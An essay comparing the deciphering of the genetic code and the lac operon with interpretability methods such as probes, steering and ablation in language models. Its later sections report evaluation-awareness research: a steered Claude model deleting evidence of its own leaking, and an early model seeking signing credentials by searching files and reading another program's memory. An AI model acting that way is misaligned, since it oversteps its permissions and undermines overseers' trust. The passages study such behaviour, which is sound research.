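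Nirenberg and Matthaei began with RNA from ribosomes, which Nirenberg expected to contain a little template. This RNA raised the radioactivity in protein by only about 30 counts a minute, but he jumped for joy. RNA from tobacco mosaic virus worked far better. Synthetic RNA was an obvious next step, and colleagues at the NIH had some in their freezers. One kind, poly-U, is a chain in which every base is uracil. According to Sharrer's *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, Matthaei put it into 20 tubes of extract on 27 May 1961, each with a different radioactive amino acid. The tube with phenylalanine produced radioactive protein.

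Nirenberg and Matthaei also tried other synthetic RNAs with radioactive phenylalanine:

| RNA added to the extract | Counts per minute per milligram of protein |
|---|---|
| none | 44 |
| poly-U | 39,800 |
| poly-A | 50 |
| poly-C | 38 |
| A and U in random order | 53 |
| poly-U with twice as much poly-A | 60 |

Poly-A pairs with poly-U, so the last row suggests that a ribosome can read only single-stranded RNA. Uracil units that weren't linked into a chain also had no effect.

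Poly-U had little effect on the 17 other amino acids they reported. In a group of 11, the count rose from 276 to 899, whereas for phenylalanine it rose from 68 to 38,300. To check that the extract was making protein in the normal way, they left out one component at a time. The complete mixture gave 29,500 counts, compared with 52 without ribosomes and 83 without an energy supply. An enzyme that destroys RNA reduced the count to 120, while one that destroys DNA hardly changed it. Like a pure chain of phenylalanine, the product dissolved in one unusual solvent but not in sixteen others.

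This result refuted the comma-free code. That code has to exclude every codon that repeats a single base, because a run of them could be read from several starting points, so poly-U should have specified nothing. The argument holds for codons of any length above one base, which matters because Nirenberg and Matthaei did not yet know the length. Someone who believed in the comma-free code would have had little reason to spend a day on poly-U. Nirenberg and Matthaei did not mention the theory in their paper.

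But their test, like that of Zamecnik's group, detected only protein that clumped together in acid. Poly-A specifies a chain of lysine, which dissolves in that acid, so they missed the chain at first. A rival laboratory that used a different acid treatment found it.

Nirenberg presented the poly-U result to a mostly empty room at a congress in Moscow in August 1961. Meselson told Crick about it, and Crick had Nirenberg give the talk again to more than 1,000 people. Nautilus reports that Meselson hugged Nirenberg afterwards and described Crick's reaction as joy, even though the result made much of Crick and Brenner's work on the code redundant.

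### One, two and three insertions

By then, Crick and Brenner were close to working out how cells read the code. *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins* (Crick, Barnett and colleagues, 1961) did this using only crosses between mutant phages. The experiments used a gene that phage T4 needs to grow on one strain of *E. coli* but not on another. A plaque on the first strain therefore showed that the gene worked.

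They made their first mutant with proflavin, a yellow dye. They thought such dyes add or remove a base, whereas many other chemicals swap one base for another. A swap often leaves a gene partly working, but only six of the 126 mutants they made with a related dye kept any function.

A made-up sentence of three-letter words shows why adding a base would do so much damage. Suppose the cell reads it from the first letter, three letters at a time, with no spaces between words.

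| Change | How it reads in threes |
|---|---|
| none | OUR PET FOX HID ONE RED HAT AND RAN |
| one Z inserted | OUR PZE TFO XHI DON ERE DHA TAN DRA N |
| two Zs inserted | OUR PZE TFZ OXH IDO NER EDH ATA NDR AN |
| three Zs inserted | OUR PZE TFZ OXH ZID ONE RED HAT AND RAN |
| one Z inserted, one H removed | OUR PZE TFO XID ONE RED HAT AND RAN |

One or two insertions garble everything after them. After a third, the sentence has one extra word and a garbled stretch, but the rest reads correctly. An insertion followed by a removal has a similar effect. A protein might still work if the garbled stretch fell in an unimportant part. Crick and colleagues were lucky, because the gene kept much of its function even when a large deletion removed the whole region they were studying.

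They could not see any of these changes in the DNA, so they looked for descendants of their first mutant that had recovered. In at least 18 cases, the original mutation was still there, together with a second one nearby that also disabled the gene when it occurred alone. They called the first mutation plus and its partners minus, then found new plus mutations that repaired the minus ones, and repeated the process until they had about 80 mutations. They did not know which sign stood for an added base, but their argument did not require it.

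If the theory was right, two mutations of the same sign should never repair each other. Crick and colleagues tried 14 such pairs, and none worked. For 28 pairs of opposite sign, they predicted that 19 would work and nine would fail, because in those nine the misread stretch included a triplet the cell could not accept. All 28 predictions were correct. They then put three mutations of the same sign into one gene. All six such combinations worked, although the same mutations had disabled the gene singly and in pairs. Lawrence (2016), in *Francis Crick*, describes Crick looking at the plaques and telling Leslie Barnett that they were the only two people in the world who knew it was a triplet code.

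The conclusion follows from arithmetic. Suppose a codon has n bases and each plus mutation shifts the reading by m bases. One or two such mutations leave the reading out of step, so neither m nor 2m is a multiple of n. Three put it back in step, so 3m is a multiple of n. Therefore n must be a multiple of 3. The simplest case is n = 3 and m = 1, but codons of six bases would also fit if each mutation added or removed two. Crick and colleagues thought this unlikely, because two different kinds of chemical would both have to add or remove an even number of bases, but they could not rule it out.

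They also showed that reading starts from a fixed point. A mutation in one gene normally has no effect on its neighbour. But when a deletion had joined two neighbouring genes, a plus or minus mutation in the first stopped the second from working, and adding a mutation of the opposite sign restored it. In a comma-free code, an insertion would have spoiled only the triplets around it, because the cell would have found the correct grouping again right after them. The phage experiments were therefore evidence against a comma-free code, independent of the poly-U result. They were also done in living cells, so the result could not be an artefact of an artificial extract.

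The same mutants suggested that most triplets specify an amino acid. If only 20 of the 64 did, the chance that ten misread triplets in a row all specified an amino acid would be (20/64)¹⁰, or about 1 in 110,000. Yet the partners of the first mutation were spread over about a tenth of the gene, a stretch that Crick and colleagues estimated at some 20 amino acids. With the modern count of 61 meaningful triplets, the chance is about 62 per cent.

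Experiments with Nirenberg's extract could not easily have settled the length of a codon. Matthaei et al. compared the amounts of poly-U added and phenylalanine in the product, and found only 1.2 to 1.8 uracils per phenylalanine. This ratio is consistent with a triplet code only if ribosomes read each RNA more than once. The phage experiments, for their part, could not show which amino acid any triplet stands for, and nobody could have completed the code by crossing mutants. Crick and colleagues combined the two results to conclude that UUU probably stands for phenylalanine, and predicted that the code might be solved within a year.

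### Sixty-four triplets

Deciphering the code took five years. Severo Ochoa of New York University had shared a Nobel Prize in 1959, and his laboratory had found an enzyme that joins bases into RNA in random order. He had a large group and a stock of synthetic RNAs, and soon after the Moscow meeting he told the press that his technique could decipher the code. Nirenberg had one postdoctoral fellow and half a laboratory. He visited Ochoa, hoping they would compete less fiercely once they had met, but the visit made no difference.

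Both groups first used RNAs with two or more kinds of base in random order. Suppose an RNA has three As for every C. Then (3/4)³, or 42 per cent, of its triplets should be AAA. Each triplet with two As and one C should make up 14 per cent, and each with one A and two Cs about 5 per cent. If the extract takes up a third as much asparagine as lysine, asparagine's codon probably has two As and one C. But this does not show whether it is AAC, ACA or CAA. According to *Understanding biochemistry*, RNAs made of A and C produced proteins with six amino acids, so the order of the bases remained unknown in the codons for four of them.

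Nirenberg and Philip Leder solved the problem of order in 1964 with another simple test. They found that an RNA only three bases long, though too short to direct protein synthesis, makes a ribosome bind the matching transfer RNA. They loaded transfer RNA with a radioactive amino acid, mixed it with ribosomes and a triplet, and poured the mixture through a filter that catches ribosomes but lets unbound transfer RNA through. If the filter became radioactive, the triplet matched the amino acid. Leder recalls in ASBMB Today's *A 'mad race to the finish'* that three uracils held phenylalanine's transfer RNA but two did not, which was direct chemical evidence that three bases are enough.

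The test needed all 64 triplets, most of which nobody had ever made. Leder saw an advertisement for the 16 possible pairs of bases, which cost about $1,500 each and to which he could add a third base. Other people at the NIH helped. The Office of NIH History's *Translating the Code of Life* records that Robert Martin stopped his own research to make RNAs for Nirenberg. Leon Heppel, an expert on nucleic acids, pointed the group to a method that he had published in a single sentence. Merton Bernfield used it to make almost half of the triplets, on the understanding that he could then study the enzyme involved, which interested him more. Ochoa stopped competing with Nirenberg in 1964.

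The chemist H. Gobind Khorana made RNAs with exact repeating sequences. One of them, CACACACA..., contains only the triplets CAC and ACA, and produces a protein in which histidine and threonine alternate. The mixed RNAs had shown that histidine's codon has one A and two Cs, so CAC must code for histidine and ACA for threonine. The alternation is also evidence against codons of six bases, because those would all be the same in this RNA and the protein would contain only one kind of amino acid.

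Nirenberg later said that Khorana's results added little, because his own group had already identified most of the codons. He was Khorana's competitor, and his view undervalues a second method. Nirenberg's test showed that a triplet could hold a transfer RNA on a ribosome, but it didn't make any protein, so it was useful to have Khorana's method, which did. The code was essentially complete by 1966, and the two men shared a Nobel Prize with Robert Holley in 1968.

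### Why a newcomer got there first

Zamecnik's group had cell extracts and Ochoa's had synthetic RNA, but Nirenberg had an extract sensitive enough to show what an RNA did, and neighbours who gave him RNA free. He had also made the test faster. The usual method took two days, mostly because of repeated spinning and washing. Nirenberg collected the protein on a filter and washed it there in seconds, which increased the two men's output more than fivefold. Because a trial now took a day, they could try RNAs without a theory of which would work.

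It is harder to say how much Nirenberg gained from being an outsider. He was not committed to any proposed code, but neither were most biochemists. Ames's warning was also reasonable. Nirenberg published nothing for two years, and he thought nobody would have given him a grant for the project, though he did not need one at the NIH. Other newcomers may have taken a similar risk and found nothing.

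The extract's results were also less reliable when they needed more interpretation. During the poly-U experiment, Nirenberg was in California, working with Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Akira Tsugita on the RNA of tobacco mosaic virus. The three reported that this RNA directed the extract to make the virus's coat protein, but they were wrong and published a retraction. Tsugita had analysed only the fractions where he expected pieces of the coat protein, and had thrown away the material in between. Poly-U contained only one kind of base, so its product was simpler to identify and there was much less room for such a mistake.

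### Reading a property from activations

Interpretability researchers also have simple tests with a direct readout. To make a probe, they can record a network's activations on two sets of inputs that differ in one property, such as prompts that come from tests and prompts from ordinary users. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose average activations are (4, 1) for the test prompts and (1, 2) for the ordinary ones. The difference is (3, −1), so a natural score for any prompt is

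3 × (first activation) − 1 × (second activation).

The average test prompt scores 11 and the average ordinary one scores 1, so we could set the threshold halfway between them, at 6. A new prompt with activations (3.5, 1.2) scores 9.3, so the probe classifies it as a test.

The same difference can serve as a steering vector. Subtracting (3, −1) from the new prompt's activations gives (0.5, 2.2), which scores −0.7, well on the ordinary side of the threshold. A linear probe on a real layer is also a weighted sum, but over thousands of numbers, and researchers often train its weights instead of computing them from averages.

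Such a probe can take little compute to use even when its training labels take a lot to produce. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes one that detects whether a hint in a question influenced a model's answer. To label the training examples, the researchers ran the model on each question with and without the hint and compared its probabilities for the answers, but the trained probe needs only one run.

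### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In a steering experiment, Anthropic examined whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests. The experiment used 100 invented scenarios, each of which gives a model an opportunity to do something unethical, usually for its own benefit. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model misbehaved in none of them, but said in more than 80 per cent of its responses that the situation looked like a test.

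The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two contrasting texts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing" and one describing an AI in conversation with a user. They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations at every token.

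All 14 interventions made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misbehaviour, mostly in 1 to 5 per cent of scenarios and in at most 8 or 9 per cent. In one scenario, company emails show that the model has been leaking material and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. The model normally refused to do this, without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files when the testing direction was suppressed.

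Damaging a network in any way might make it behave worse, so Anthropic also subtracted ten random features of the same strength as the others. These produced no misbehaviour. This control serves the same purpose as poly-A and poly-C did in the poly-U experiment, though the effect here is far smaller. Eight failures in 100 is the largest of 14 results, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate an effect. A score of 0 out of 100 also does not prove that the true rate is zero, since a model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time would get that score about one time in 20. Still, several relevant directions produced misbehaviour and the random ones did not, so the tests probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

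Anthropic did not conclude that the model was pretending to be good. Recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles, and even with these directions suppressed it misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, at about 11 per cent. The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features only weakly distinguished good responses from bad ones. In the file-deletion case, the model unusually acted without reasoning about the deletion, possibly because steering had made it take every available action without much thought.

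### Simple probes and more elaborate methods

Simple probes have done well in comparisons where researchers have plenty of labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether adding probes built on sparse autoencoder features helps a researcher who already has several standard kinds of probe. With up to 1,024 training examples per task and balanced classes, having the extra probes to choose from slightly reduced performance. This setting most favours simple methods, because ready-made features can add little when labels are abundant.

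It is much harder when nobody knows the right labels. A model may recognise a test without writing that it does, so how often it writes about being tested is a poor guide to how often it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up being tested unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11 per cent. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite this comparison in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and describe a way to get labels. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that print the symbol § when they believe they are being tested. Further training taught it to print the symbol without discussing tests in its reasoning.

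They then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that came before it, using ten linear probes and two more elaborate methods. One, the Jacobian Lens, translates activations into words by estimating their average effect on the model's output. The other, an Activation Oracle, is a copy of the model trained to answer questions in plain language about activations. None of the methods consistently did better than chance. Because the researchers had built all of them on the original model, the methods had no information about what the symbol meant.

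This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to use a probe as an alarm, but the symbol is an imperfect label. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the symbol appeared in 94.3 per cent of responses to one set of harmful requests, but in only 0.4 per cent of responses to a set of scenarios about misbehaving AI agents. The agent scenarios are more like Anthropic's, and in them the symbol seems to be missing from most of the responses it should mark. Some of the probes' apparent errors could therefore be errors in the labels. Nirenberg had a much easier check, because he could compare his product with real polyphenylalanine.

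Donnelly and colleagues tested detection, so their result does not overturn that of the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, largely distinguished tests from real use, but that it had found only modest effects on the model's behaviour. Steering could also become less useful as a test if models learn to recognise it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report when researchers had added a vector to their activations. The models detected up to 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts they had not seen in training. Detecting the vectors did not make the models harder to steer, and on one set of factual questions they were easier to steer than before training.

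### Detecting without explaining

The usual objection to probes is that a network may not use the information they find. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) puts this as "Decodability is not causality". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that probes have recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), complex probes are generally more accurate but make it unclear whether the network encodes the property or the probe computes it from other clues. One remedy is to prefer the simplest probe that works, and to treat a property as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

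Steering partly answers the objection because it changes the network and measures the result, which makes it closer than probing to adding poly-U to an extract. But it does not show the steps between the change and the result, and Anthropic said it did not understand the mechanism behind the Sonnet 4.5 effect.

Nirenberg's test did not show such steps either. It connected an RNA with an amino acid, and would have given the same counts even if nobody had known about transfer RNA. Biologists could still build on each result, because the code had only 64 entries and they knew when the list was complete. Each new concept in a network needs its own probe, and nobody has a list of the concepts. Biologists also knew from the phage experiments that the bases are read in threes from a fixed starting point. Interpretability researchers know less about how a network's concepts fit together. *Why Linear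 Interpretability Works* (2026) calls the success of linear probes surprising and largely unexplained, and proposes that constraints in the architecture of networks cause it. If a theory of this kind is correct, researchers could use it to predict which properties a linear probe should be able to find, and a probe that found nothing would then be much more informative.

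## The lac operon: reasoning from mutants, and generalising from bacteria

Someone who knows the genetic code can tell which protein a gene specifies, but not when the cell will make it. According to Macmillan's *Discovery of the lac System*, *E. coli* makes over 1,000 times as much beta-galactosidase, the enzyme that digests lactose, when lactose is present as when it is absent. Around 1960, François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained the difference by proposing a molecule that nobody had isolated and a site on the DNA where it acts. They inferred both mainly from mutants that made the enzyme at the wrong time.

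In *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (1965), Monod recalled that he came to the problem by accident. In 1940 he grew bacteria on pairs of sugars and found that with some pairs they grew, stopped completely and then grew again. A colleague, André Lwoff, said this might have to do with enzyme adaptation, which Monod had never heard of.

Experiments with radioactive amino acids showed that the cell builds the enzyme that digests lactose from scratch after an inducer, a substance that switches on production, arrives. This contradicted the natural guess that lactose shaped the enzyme or activated a precursor already in the cell. Monod's group then tried chemical relatives of lactose. Some were powerful inducers although the enzyme could not digest them, while another was easy to digest but induced nothing. The inducer therefore had to act on some other part of the cell. Monod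 admitted that he still kept trying to save the idea of a structural link between inducer and enzyme until 1957.

### Two ways to break a switch

Some mutants, which biologists call constitutive, made beta-galactosidase all the time. The same mutations also switched on a permease, which brings lactose into the cell, and a transacetylase of unknown function. Each of the three proteins had its own gene, so the mutations had to be in a fourth gene, called I, that controlled the other three.

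The normal I gene might make something that blocks production of the enzyme until lactose inactivates it, or the mutant gene might make an internal inducer that takes the place of lactose. A cell with one normal and one mutant copy of I should behave normally if the normal gene makes a blocker, but produce the enzyme constantly if the mutant gene makes an inducer. The mating experiments with Arthur Pardee that had pointed towards messenger RNA also showed which explanation was right. The cells came under normal control, though only slowly, as one would expect if a blocker had to accumulate.

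Jacob and Monod called the blocker the repressor. On this account, lactose switches the genes on by inhibiting the repressor. Monod and Melvin Cohn had half-seriously discussed this kind of double inhibition as the "theory of double bluff", but Monod believed it only after the physicist Leo Szilard proposed the same thing at a seminar in Paris. Meanwhile, Jacob, who worked at the other end of the corridor, had found that an inhibitor in the cell also keeps a dormant phage from multiplying.

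A repressor needs a site to act on, and damage to that site would also make the genes constitutive. Jacob (1965) explained in *Genetics of the bacterial cell* how to tell the two kinds of damage apart. The situation is like a house with two doors, each controlled by a radio receiver, and two transmitters that both send a signal keeping the doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still keeps both doors shut, but if one receiver breaks, its door opens while the other stays shut.

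To do the same with genes, Jacob and Monod needed bacteria with two copies of the lactose genes, but *E. coli* normally has one. They added the second copy using a small extra piece of DNA that passes between bacteria and had picked up the lactose region. In *L'opéron*, Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) predicted what the damaged site, which they named the operator, would do in such cells, and then reported the results. They could measure the output of each copy separately because they used versions of the enzyme gene whose product was inactive but detectable with antibodies.

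The table follows Macmillan's *Mutations Affecting the lac Operon*. Z⁺ makes working beta-galactosidase and Z⁻ does not. I⁻ makes no working repressor, Iˢ makes one that lactose cannot inactivate, and Oᶜ is an operator that the repressor cannot bind. A slash separates two copies of the lac region in one cell.

| Genotype | Enzyme without lactose | Enzyme with lactose | Hypothesis ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
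| I⁺ O⁺ Z⁺ | no | yes | (normal cell) |
| I⁻ O⁺ Z⁺ | yes | yes | the I gene is needed to make the enzyme |
| I⁺ Oᶜ Z⁺ | yes | yes | a working I gene is always enough to keep Z off |
| I⁺ O⁺ Z⁻ / I⁻ O⁺ Z⁺ | no | yes | I⁻ makes an internal inducer; I acts only on its own DNA |
| I⁺ O⁺ Z⁻ / I⁺ Oᶜ Z⁺ | yes | yes | a normal operator can control genes on other DNA |
| I⁺ O⁺ Z⁺ / I⁺ Oᶜ Z⁻ | no | yes | Oᶜ makes a product that spreads through the cell |
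| Iˢ O⁺ Z⁺ / I⁺ O⁺ Z⁺ | no | no | Iˢ cells merely lack something that I⁺ could supply |

The fifth and sixth cells contain the same genes and differ only in which operator sits next to the working Z. If the operator acted through a product that moved around the cell, the two would behave alike. They behave differently, so the operator must be a stretch of DNA that controls only the genes attached to it. Jacob and colleagues called an operator together with its genes an operon.

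The last row came from a prediction. Monod reasoned that the repressor must recognise both the inducer and the operator, and that a mutation might destroy its ability to recognise the inducer but not the operator. Such a repressor would keep the genes off permanently, even in a cell with a normal copy of I. He and his colleagues found two such mutants, and Suzanne Bourgeois later isolated about twenty more.

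One of the group's inferences was wrong. Jacob and colleagues also predicted that some damage to the operator would permanently switch off all the genes it controls. They found mutants that had lost both the enzyme and the permease, mapped the mutations close to the operator and took this as confirmation. Later work traced the losses to stop signals near the beginning of Z, which also reduce production from genes further along the same messenger. Both causes fit the predicted behaviour, so the prediction could not distinguish between them.

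The repressor was still known only by its effects. It might have been an RNA, which could recognise the operator by base pairing, but Monod argued that probably only a protein could also recognise a small molecule such as an inducer. Bourgeois, Cohn and Leslie Orgel then showed that some I⁻ mutations created stop signals that cut a protein short. In his Nobel lecture in December 1965, Monod compared himself to a police inspector who finds a corpse with a dagger in its back and deduces that there is an assassin, but cannot describe him.

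Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor in 1966 by looking for a protein that bound radioactive IPTG, an inducer that the cell cannot digest. The repressor has four identical subunits, according to Macmillan. In the test tube, it bound to DNA containing the operator and came off when IPTG was present. The operator is 17 to 25 bases long, and changing a single base can stop the repressor from binding.

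### An exception in the same bacterium

Monod had always hoped that one mechanism would explain how cells control all their enzymes, and in the early 1950s he thought it was induction. He tried to show that a cell's own substances induce an enzyme that makes tryptophan, an amino acid. He found instead that tryptophan stops the cell from making the enzyme. This was the first known case of repression, and he later said he had discovered it while trying to support a false hypothesis. After the work on lactose, repression looked like the general mechanism. Jacob told his Nobel audience that the *E. coli* genome consists of operons and that a loop of regulatory gene, repressor and operator inhibits each one.

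Earlier that year Ellis Englesberg had published evidence that the genes for digesting another sugar, arabinose, are controlled in the opposite way. A cell that loses the I gene has its lactose genes always on, whereas a cell that loses the corresponding arabinose gene, *araC*, cannot switch its arabinose genes on. Iˢ mutants could not switch on their lactose genes either, but adding a normal copy of the I gene did not fix them, while adding a normal copy of *araC* did fix the arabinose mutants. Deleting a gene also cannot create an overactive repressor. The simplest explanation was that *araC* makes an activator, a protein the cell needs to switch the genes on. Biologists call this positive control.

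Many biologists resisted this conclusion for years. They could keep the rule by supposing that the product of *araC* disables an undiscovered repressor. This was a fair objection, since lactose itself works by inhibiting an inhibitor. But if a second repressor existed, mutants that lacked it should have had their arabinose genes on even without *araC*, and nobody had found mutants that could be explained only by such a repressor. In 1971 researchers showed that cell-free extracts needed AraC protein to make arabinose enzymes efficiently.

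According to *AraC Functional Suppressors of Mutations in the C-Terminal Domain of the RpoA*, AraC activates the arabinose genes when bound to arabinose and represses them when arabinose is absent, because binding the sugar moves part of the protein from one site on the DNA to another. The lactose operon also needs an activator, Crp, to work at full strength. So Jacob and Monod were right about the repressor, but the first exception to their general rule came from the organism they were studying, and partly from the same operon.

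### Elephants and split genes

The other generalisation, that what is true for bacteria is also true for elephants, was much bolder. *The unseen world* traces this saying of Jacob and Monod's to the Dutch microbiologist Albert Kluyver, who wrote "From elephant to butyric acid bacterium—it is all the same". Kluyver was referring to how cells obtain energy, for which he had good evidence. *The cognitive cell* calls Monod's version an overstatement but agrees that simple organisms can teach biologists a great deal about complex ones.

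In 1977 two groups, led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, were studying an adenovirus, which infects human cells and uses their machinery to express its genes. They let the virus's messenger RNA pair with its DNA and looked at the result under an electron microscope. In bacteria a gene and its messenger match from end to end. In the adenovirus, loops of unpaired DNA stuck out because the messenger had no sequence to match them. The cell had copied the whole stretch into RNA, cut out some parts, now called introns, and joined the rest, now called exons.

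Until then biologists had assumed that each protein corresponds to a continuous stretch of DNA. Another complication came in 1976, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when researchers found overlapping genes, in which a cell makes two proteins from one stretch of DNA by starting at different points. That discovery came from a phage, so biologists could have learned from a simple system that genes need not be separate units. But they could hardly have learned about introns from bacteria, whose genes for proteins almost never contain them. The operon did not generalise well either. CSUSB's *Gene regulation in bacteria* describes operons as very rare in organisms whose cells have nuclei.

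The genetic code did carry over from bacteria to animals. In 1967 Nirenberg's laboratory repeated its triplet-binding test with transfer RNA from bacteria, toads and guinea pigs and found almost the same code in all three. Biologists have since found only a few exceptions. In human mitochondria, for example, UGA specifies tryptophan instead of a stop. Because the code is shared, *E. coli* can make human insulin, but it cannot remove introns, so engineers have to give it a version of the gene without them.

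Crick suggested a reason for this in 1968. A change in the code would alter nearly every protein in the cell at once, and almost any such change would be fatal. A change in how the cell controls one gene may affect only a few proteins, so many different arrangements can evolve. Biologists therefore had grounds to expect more variety in regulation than in the code, even before they had looked at many organisms, and their success in generalising one discovery from *E. coli* was poor evidence that they could generalise the next.

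### Removing heads from GPT-2

Interpretability researchers infer the functions of parts in much the same way as Jacob and Monod, by breaking them. Kevin Wang and colleagues published the best-known example in 2022. They studied GPT-2 small, a public language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on sentences such as "When Priya and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Priya", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work, in three main steps:

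1. At the second "Tom", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Others reach the same result with the induction mechanism.
2. Heads at the last word pick up this information and make later heads attend less to "Tom".
3. The later heads, called name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Priya" and copy that name to the output.

To test the circuit, they measured how much more strongly the model favoured "Priya" than "Tom", a score that averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average output on similar sentences that contained three different names. This kept the general form of the sentence but removed the information about which name occurred twice. The circuit alone scored about 3.1, or 87 per cent of the full model's score.

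A circuit can pass this test and still lack parts that matter only when other parts fail. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compared the results. The results were similar for most sets of heads, but when the researchers deliberately searched for exceptions, they found sets for which the results differed substantially, so their account was incomplete.

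The most surprising result came when they removed all three name movers. These heads contributed most directly to the right answer, yet removing them lowered the score by only about 5 per cent. Eight other heads, which normally contributed little, began to copy the name instead. Researchers call this self-repair. It means that

observed drop = the part's own contribution − what later parts add to compensate.

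If a head contributes 3 to the score and later heads make up 2.8 of it, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, and a researcher who looked only at the drop would conclude that the head hardly matters. Similarly, breaking one of the two transmitters in Jacob's house changes nothing, but his second transmitter was sending its signal all along, whereas the backup heads do little until the name movers fail. Two other heads in the circuit lower the score, so the size of the drop also depends on how they respond to the removal.

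Some self-repair happens without a backup part. Just before its output, a transformer divides its list of numbers by the list's overall size. Suppose that size is 10 and all parts together contribute 6 towards an answer, which gives 0.6. Removing a head that contributes 2 should reduce this to 0.4. But if removing it also shrinks the list's size to 9, the result is 4/9, or about 0.44, so the division has repaired about a fifth of the damage. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that this effect can repair up to 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution. They also found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, but it was imperfect and varied greatly between inputs.

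Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use such cases in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to argue that showing a part matters does not show what it does. They also give an example from songbirds in which removal misleads in the opposite direction. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its singing, but birds that lose the region permanently soon sing again. The sudden change disturbs other regions that produce the song. An ablation in a network is always sudden in this sense, because the network has no chance to learn before the test.

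A partial remedy is to remove parts in combination, as geneticists do. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, activity did not recover before the movement was due. It took both results to show that each half can restore the other. In GPT-2, researchers can likewise remove the name movers and the backup heads together. They can also measure what a head adds directly to the output before removing anything, which avoids self-repair but misses the head's effects through later parts.

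### Turning a warning down

Researchers can also turn a feature down or up. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined an episode in which a user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it had no credentials for signing, and the user objected that it had signed changes before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and, after that, tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals and peaked when the model suggested reading the memory.

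When Anthropic turned this feature down, the model searched for credentials less often and pursued the task by ordinary means. If the feature were a warning that held the model back, like the lac repressor, suppressing it should have made the model more aggressive. Turning the feature moderately up also reduced the searching, but because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other scenarios, turning a feature of this kind moderately up made the bad action more common, and only a stronger increase led to refusal.

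Anthropic's explanation is that a weak signal from such a feature makes the model represent the risky action, and a strong one also triggers refusal. This fits the results, but the supporting evidence is thin. The ten emotion directions closest to the feature were all for negative, agitated emotions such as "disgusted", but the top three had a similarity to the feature of only 0.13, on a scale where identical directions score 1.

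Other directions behaved more like repressors. Adding directions for caution, perfectionism, frustration or paranoia made an early version of the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding peaceful or relaxed directions had the opposite effect. In a separate experiment, suppressing directions related to being tested modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Losing the lac repressor, by contrast, switches on all three proteins together and to the same extent.

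Jacob and Monod could infer what a part did from its loss because their mutants gave nearly all-or-nothing results, always in the same direction. In the credential experiment, the feature's effect depended on its strength, so a single intervention could mislead. Researchers would have called the feature a safeguard if they had only turned it up, and a cause of the bad behaviour if they had only turned it down. Anthropic learned more by looking at whether the model refused the action or never considered it than from the rate alone.

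### Do circuits and features recur?

Wang and colleagues explained one task in one small model. Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) then found much the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium. They also compared it with the circuit for a different task, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. About 78 per cent of the heads were the same. The result generalised to a neighbouring problem in the same system, though Englesberg's evidence had shown that researchers cannot assume this will happen.

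Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed several circuits, including the one for indirect objects, through the training of language models from the public Pythia family with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost functions during training, but other heads replaced them and the overall method stayed much the same. Models of different sizes also used similar methods. This supports a weaker form of the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different networks. In the weaker form, the same sequence of steps recurs, but the parts that carry it out can change. The 2025 work on modular addition reached a similar conclusion by treating the apparently different Clock and Pizza methods as versions of one strategy.

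Features recur less reliably, at least those that sparse autoencoders find. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features had only around 30 per cent of them in common. The language model had not changed, so the differences came from the method. A list of features from one run is better regarded as one possible description of the model than as an inventory of its parts.

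Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that individual features varied between autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in a layer of three neurons, and another finds (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). No direction in the first run matches one in the second, but both pairs span the same plane. Two researchers could therefore agree on which plane the network uses while disagreeing about every feature in it.

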